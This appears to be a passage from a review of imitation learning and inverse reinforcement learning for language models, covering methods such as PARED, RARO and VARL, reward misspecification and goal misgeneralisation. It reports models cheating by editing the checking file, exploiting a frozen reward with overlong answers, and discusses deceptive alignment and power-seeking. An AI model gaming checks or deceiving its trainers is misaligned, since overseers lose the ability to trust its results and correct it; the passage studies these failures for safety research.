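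Closer matching does not explain every gain. On raw Python files, where no program could check the answers, accuracy was 50.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 54.8% after energy-based fine-tuning, but the feature losses were almost identical, at 0.320 and 0.321. A feature network with random weights worked only slightly worse than the trained one, so the method may not depend much on what the features represent. During training the model wrote only eight tokens at a time, and Jelassi and colleagues have not tested the method on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

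The method doesn't produce a reward that can be reused to train another model, because its score requires an expert answer to the same prompt and changes as the model's average changes.

### Eight named features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) wanted a reward that engineers could inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores given by another language model, the response's length, and the shares of five topics found automatically from the words used.

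A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability $D$ that a response came from the expert. It uses a weighted sum of 44 numbers (the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products), so an engineer can read off each weight. The reward is $\log D$, and the discriminator is refitted as the model changes. The best discriminator of this form does no better than chance if and only if the expert and the model have the same average for each of the 44 numbers. It can't detect anything the features leave out, such as a false statement that doesn't affect the helpfulness score.

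The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered each prompt once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. A third language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts for each audience. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
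|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | not reported |

"Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator. It made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse, so PARED's gain on that model came from useful information in the demonstrations as well as from the two scores. But on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the direct reward won 75.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and PARED 61.8%.

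PARED's gain after supervised fine-tuning also didn't come from a closer match. When training started from the original Qwen model, the distance between the model's features and the expert's fell from 0.065 to 0.020. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the distance rose from 0.0075 to 0.024, even though the win rate improved.

### Learning with and without a verifier

A discriminator can also take the full answers as input instead of a short list of features. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used this approach to teach models to reason when the demonstrations contain only final answers. Cloning is difficult in this setting because many chains of reasoning could lead to the same answer, and the demonstrations include none of them.

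The method, called RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees that answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic picks its answer instead. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie, which keeps training stable once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's.

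| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | not applicable |

The first task used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other two used one with 7 billion. On general mathematics, the best competing method without a verifier (a program that checks answers) reached 49.3%. RARO therefore closed much, but not all, of the gap to training with a verifier.

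In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) keep the verifier and use demonstrations for what it can't check. Their method, VARL, calculates the reward by multiplying the verifier's score, which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. The reward is therefore zero for a wrong answer, however human it looks, and low for a correct answer that is easy to recognise as the model's.

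The first test of VARL was fixing bugs in programs. Training on unit tests alone taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, against the instructions in the prompt. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on unit tests alone did, while keeping edits nearly as small as those of human programmers.

Another test deliberately let the model cheat by editing the file that checked its arithmetic. Ordinary reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning led the model to cheat in more than 96% of its answers, even with a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of problems the model solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating rose early in VARL training and then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it. This protection depends on the demonstrations, only 10% of which contained cheating.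 If most had, copying them would have encouraged it.

When Damani and colleagues removed the verifier, the discriminator kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. RARO did improve accuracy without a verifier, possibly because its critic generates reasoning before giving a verdict and can compare the model's answer with the expert's. On general mathematics with the smallest model, RARO scored 41.3%. It scored 35.9% without the critic's reasoning and 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison, both close to the 35.7% from supervised fine-tuning. The two methods were tested on different tasks and models, so this explanation remains uncertain.

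### What a language-model judge can show

The results for PARED, poems and stories all depend on language models acting as judges. PARED's judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. This judge, which had instructions for each audience, therefore preferred the trained model's responses for reasons other than their position. Leaving out ties raises the win rates. With ties included in the total, the model trained with both methods won 75% of all 800 comparisons, and the model with supervised fine-tuning alone won 65%.

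Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that people might disagree with the judge, and that the judge may have rewarded length or a familiar style. They also note that their confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts, so a second training run or another judge could give a different result. Because the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, the experiments provide little evidence about imitating people, despite the paper's title.

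A judge that compares two responses at a time also can't detect that a model keeps writing the same thing, because the repetition shows only across many responses. In Damani and colleagues' experiment with stories, training on a judge's preferences alone produced a slightly higher win rate than VARL. But more than half of the stories from preference training had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's mix of tones was much closer to that of human stories.

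### Can the learned score be reused?

Rewards from adversarial training often failed to train new agents on simulated robots, and the same could happen with text. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the reward implied by IQ-Learn with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was as high as 0.65 for summaries, but 0.43 for translations and only 0.17 for mathematics. For log probabilities from supervised fine-tuning, it was close to zero. They did not train a new model on the reward, so the correlations show that it contained some information about quality, but not that training a model to maximise it would improve quality.

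Wiliński and colleagues used PARED's score to choose the best of 16 responses from another model. GPT-5.1's responses scored higher than that model's in 83% of pairs for adults and 91% for children. But the chosen response beat a randomly selected one in only 58.2% of comparisons, again leaving out ties. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which could be chance. Finding the best of one model's responses is a different task from telling two models apart, and the 16 responses were often similar.

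They also tried freezing the discriminator and training a model on its score. The discriminator gave positive weight to length, since the expert's responses tended to be longer than the original model's. Starting from the supervised fine-tuned model, training raised the average response length from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own about 92% of the time.

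| Discriminator | Win rate with length as a feature | Win rate without length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Refitting kept the average response at about 650 tokens, because the discriminator could reduce the reward for length once responses became too long. But a score that must keep changing is specific to the current model, so it isn't a fixed reward. Without length as a feature, the frozen score worked almost as well as the refitted one. A fixed reward from demonstrations can therefore be good enough for training, but here engineers first had to find and remove the feature the model could exploit.

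RARO's critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the model answer each mathematics question 16 times and used the critic to choose a winner in a knockout tournament. This raised the smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The critic can therefore judge answers without an expert answer for comparison, at least when the answers come from the model it was trained with. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable reward to future work. Damani and colleagues report no test of reusing VARL's discriminator.

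Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested reuse most directly, in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted AIRL. A discriminator that only had to separate the expert's reasoning from the model's could do so by style, so they counted the model's reasoning as good whenever it reached the same final answer as the expert, and added copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples.

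Training on the best of three versions of the resulting reward, chosen separately for each combination of model and task, did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations. On school mathematics problems, one model improved from 70.1% to 85.8%. The same reward raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points when used to choose among 16 answers, and it located the step where the reasoning went wrong with up to 86.1% accuracy. In most cases it also worked on other tasks and with other models.

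A single score at the end of the answer was the best training signal in seven of the nine combinations, and a score for every token was best in only one. Comparing final answers with the expert's is a simple form of verification, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of verifiers. This comparison works for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where two correct answers should agree, but it would not work for stories or poems.

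## Is imitation safer than optimising an inferred reward?

A developer with demonstrations can train an agent to match them, or infer a reward from them and train the agent to maximise it. An agent trained the second way may exploit errors in the inferred reward. When Wiliński and colleagues froze PARED's discriminator, for example, the model raised its score by writing overlong answers. Long answers do little harm, but a more capable agent could do a lot of harm by exploiting such an error.

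### How a small error grows

An inferred reward can be nearly right in every state the expert visits, and optimising it can still lead to a terrible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The reward is 0 in the first state, −1 in the second and a large value $M$ in the third, which sends the agent back to the first. In the first two states the agent can stay or move on, but when it tries to leave the first, it succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$.

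With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{15}$, the best policy always tries to move on. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the first state, and earns 19. Suppose an observer infers every reward correctly except the second state's, which it infers to be 2 instead of −1.

| Policy | Share of time in the second state | Inferred reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
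| Always move on (the expert) | 1/17 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Stay in the second state | 1 | 2 | −1 |

An agent that optimises the inferred reward stays in the second state forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Checking the inferred reward against the expert's data would reveal little of this error, because the expert is rarely in the second state. The average error is only 0.18 per step over the expert's visits, but 3 over the optimiser's. A learner that matches the expert's state distribution earns 1.12 per step, however wrong the inferred reward is.

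The error in this example comes from treating a means as an end. A person might choose the second state because it leads to the third, just as someone might choose vegetables over ice cream for their health. One common way to learn a reward is to ask people to compare short recordings of behaviour and assume they consider only the rewards within each recording. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people also consider what happens afterwards, and the recordings are one step long, the inferred reward can equal each state's long-run value plus a constant. In the example, the second state's inferred reward would then be 16.8 higher than the first's, although its true reward is 1 lower.

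They also proved that in this environment, mixing even a small fixed proportion of long-run value into the reward leads to the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect similar failures in other environments where the agent can linger in a state that is useful only as a step towards another, and can't often return to the state worth reaching.

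### Could an imitator cause a catastrophe?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that gained control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

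Most of the paper answers six objections. One is *deceptive alignment*, in which a trained system may contain an agent with its own goal that imitates humans during training to avoid being changed, then pursues that goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that an inner agent can help predict human behaviour without believing that anything exists beyond the next training update, so training does little to favour one that plans further ahead. Some other part of the network also has to work out what a human would do, so the inner agent only has to approve the answer. Approving every answer doesn't require an agent, so they argue that training should gradually replace it with something that always approves. They admit that this reply depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

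Another objection is that an imitator that can predict how people plan must be able to plan, and the best plan for almost any goal might be to seize power first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator only needs to simulate human planning, which is often a bit lazy. Working out a plan to predict what someone will do is also different from carrying out that plan.

Their argument is about extinction, so it does not rule out lesser harms. For example, a faithful imitation of Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver still hits other cars. The argument also applies most directly to behavioural cloning, since a policy trained by GAIL or a similar method can sometimes raise the discriminator's score without becoming more like the expert.

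### What imitation gives up

Imitation also limits what a system can achieve. Paul Christiano points out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, that Abbeel and Ng's method never does better than the expert and copies every quirk its features can measure.

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of his sequence on value learning, Rohin Shah describes a more ambitious aim, in which an AI system learns a utility function (here, a reward that can depend on the whole history) that captures what people care about. By optimising it, the system could make the world better for people than they could themselves. But Shah warns that small errors in specifying the goal can have bad results, and that a learned function may stop being valid when circumstances change. To do better than people, the system also needs to know which of their actions were mistakes, and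 no existing model of human choice is exactly right. According to the sequence's introduction, *Value Learning*, these difficulties are why later parts reconsider whether AI systems should have utility functions at all.

There are also ways to go beyond the expert without abandoning imitation. Christiano suggests that experts could use AI systems while demonstrating, so that the next learner imitates a person with AI help. He suspects that this could eventually take performance far beyond human level, but calls it an open question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes asking a model to predict what people would do under conditions that have not occurred, which might produce work that no one in its training data could have done. The model would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do.

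*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that optimises a reward cautiously and asks a human mentor for help less and less often. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The paper proves that the agent can outperform the mentor in a toy case, but gives only informal arguments that this would happen more widely.

Imitation gives no guidance in situations that no expert has faced. A reward ranks the options in every situation, but the ranking may be wrong, as it was when the shaped reward led an agent to leave room B. If a new situation doesn't resemble the demonstrations in the right ways, neither method can be trusted, and it would be safer for the agent to ask someone.

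### When the learner can't do what the expert does

Suppose a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds, but knocks them over in 5% of attempts. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but can knock them over exactly as the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that by many natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to knock the blocks over every time, because that is the only thing the person does that the robot can copy exactly.

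The table shows this for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a transport distance. The transport distance uses a ground cost of 1 between slow and fast stacking, and 10 between failing and either kind of success. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Robot's behaviour | Jensen–Shannon | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 1.32 | 0.95 |
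| Always fails | 1.19 | 9.5 |

The transport distance gives a more sensible answer, but only because an engineer has weighted failure more heavily than slowness. Even then, the policy that matches the person most closely knocks the blocks over once in every 20 attempts, because the person does.

Imitation seems safe because the system "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano puts it, but the example shows that this isn't guaranteed when the system can't match the person exactly. We might not even want that guarantee, since the robot ought to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano thinks it is sensible to go back to maximising something, such as an inferred reward or a person's rating of each action, but he would like to avoid the risks of doing so.

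*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the expert adapt to the learner. The expert must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to make the discriminator mistake him for the learner. The person would therefore slow down and stack the blocks in 10 seconds, and the robot could then copy him. No AI system in this scheme is trained to bring about an outcome in the world, and only the person decides how to do the task.

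The scheme can teach only what the expert and the learner can both do in the same way. For example, a robot that can only crawl can't learn to move from a person who can only walk. The expert also has to understand how the discriminator tells him apart from the learner, which would be hard if the discriminator were a large neural network.

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will imitate people well, but Christiano expects that most realistic systems won't be able to mimic people exactly in any complex domain. If he is right, an imitator's safety depends largely on how its training measures the difference between its behaviour and a person's.

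### The same behaviour with different goals

An agent that matches the expert exactly in training may still behave differently in new situations. Just as many rewards can explain an expert's behaviour, several goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. An agent trained in such an environment may learn the wrong objective. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

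In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. The reward was correct throughout, but nothing in training distinguished finding lines from finding yellow things.

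Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, much as a second environment helps to identify an expert's reward. The agent's failure did not fully reveal its goal, because it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Further experiments suggested that it had learned to move right.

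Agents that fail in this way are still competent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), policies that did badly on the intended goal did well on a substitute goal that training never rewarded.

These agents learned from rewards, but similar failures occur when agents learn from others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot without being explicitly rewarded for doing so. When paired instead with a bot that visited the spheres in a very bad order, the agent followed that bot too and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

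Shah and colleagues also gave a 280-billion-parameter language model ten worked examples of how to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask for their values. When given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for missing values" and "always ask a question first", so a model could copy them perfectly while following either rule.

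The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from *goal misspecification*, in which the goal that developers give a system is an imperfect substitute for the one they intended. Optimising an inferred reward carries both risks. Imitation avoids some kinds of misspecification but can still misgeneralise. How often this happens is unclear, because Shah and colleagues, as they acknowledge, designed many of their examples to produce it.

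### Do language models learn the intended values?

A language model's earlier training can affect what it learns from demonstrations. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained two models on different documents. One model's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other's explained it by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model generalised to the value in its own documents, so the demonstrations alone did not determine which values the models learned.

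*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a less predictable effect. Researchers took versions of a model from different stages of its original training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure computer code. Some became measurably more misaligned in their answers to other questions, while others became slightly safer.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained models on documents about a charter of good behaviour and then on demonstrations of that behaviour. Even with perfect demonstrations, the models were inconsistent in following clauses that the demonstrations left out. The documents helped less when the researchers also replaced their examples of those clauses with general descriptions. This is a problem if developers hope to teach behaviour they can't demonstrate.

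Other evidence is more encouraging. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the desired traits, then on demonstrations in synthetic conversations. It reports that the demonstrations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measured how training a model on one value affects its other values. The patterns were similar across models and fine-tuning methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If such patterns hold up, developers may be able to predict how a model will generalise even when the demonstrations alone don't determine it, though the correlation is imperfect and some predictions could be wrong.

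### Inferring a language model's training goal

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a trained model as the expert and try to infer the reward behind its behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used reinforcement learning to make the models less toxic, so they knew the true training reward. They then paired non-toxic text the models produced after this training with toxic text produced before it, and trained a new reward function to score the non-toxic text higher.

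The inferred rewards classified new sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained models on these rewards. The table shows the estimated probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
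| Original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

These rewards worked about as well as the original, unlike the ones that failed to train new agents on simulated robots. But the larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward hardly changed its behaviour.

Inference on the smaller model ran for 60 rounds and produced a different reward function in each. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.80, but they assigned rewards of different sizes. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose a reward that suits the task or average several.

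Some differences between the reward functions may be harmless, such as a constant added to every score. The ambiguity matters if two of the functions rank the same pair of responses differently, which could happen even if their F1 scores were equal. Models trained on those two might then behave differently.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers already knew what the models had been trained to do. They chose examples that differed in toxicity, so the inference was likely to find a reward related to toxicity. For a model with an unknown training goal, they recommend choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, such as factual accuracy. An auditor can therefore use the method to test for a suspected goal, but it is less likely to reveal an unexpected one.
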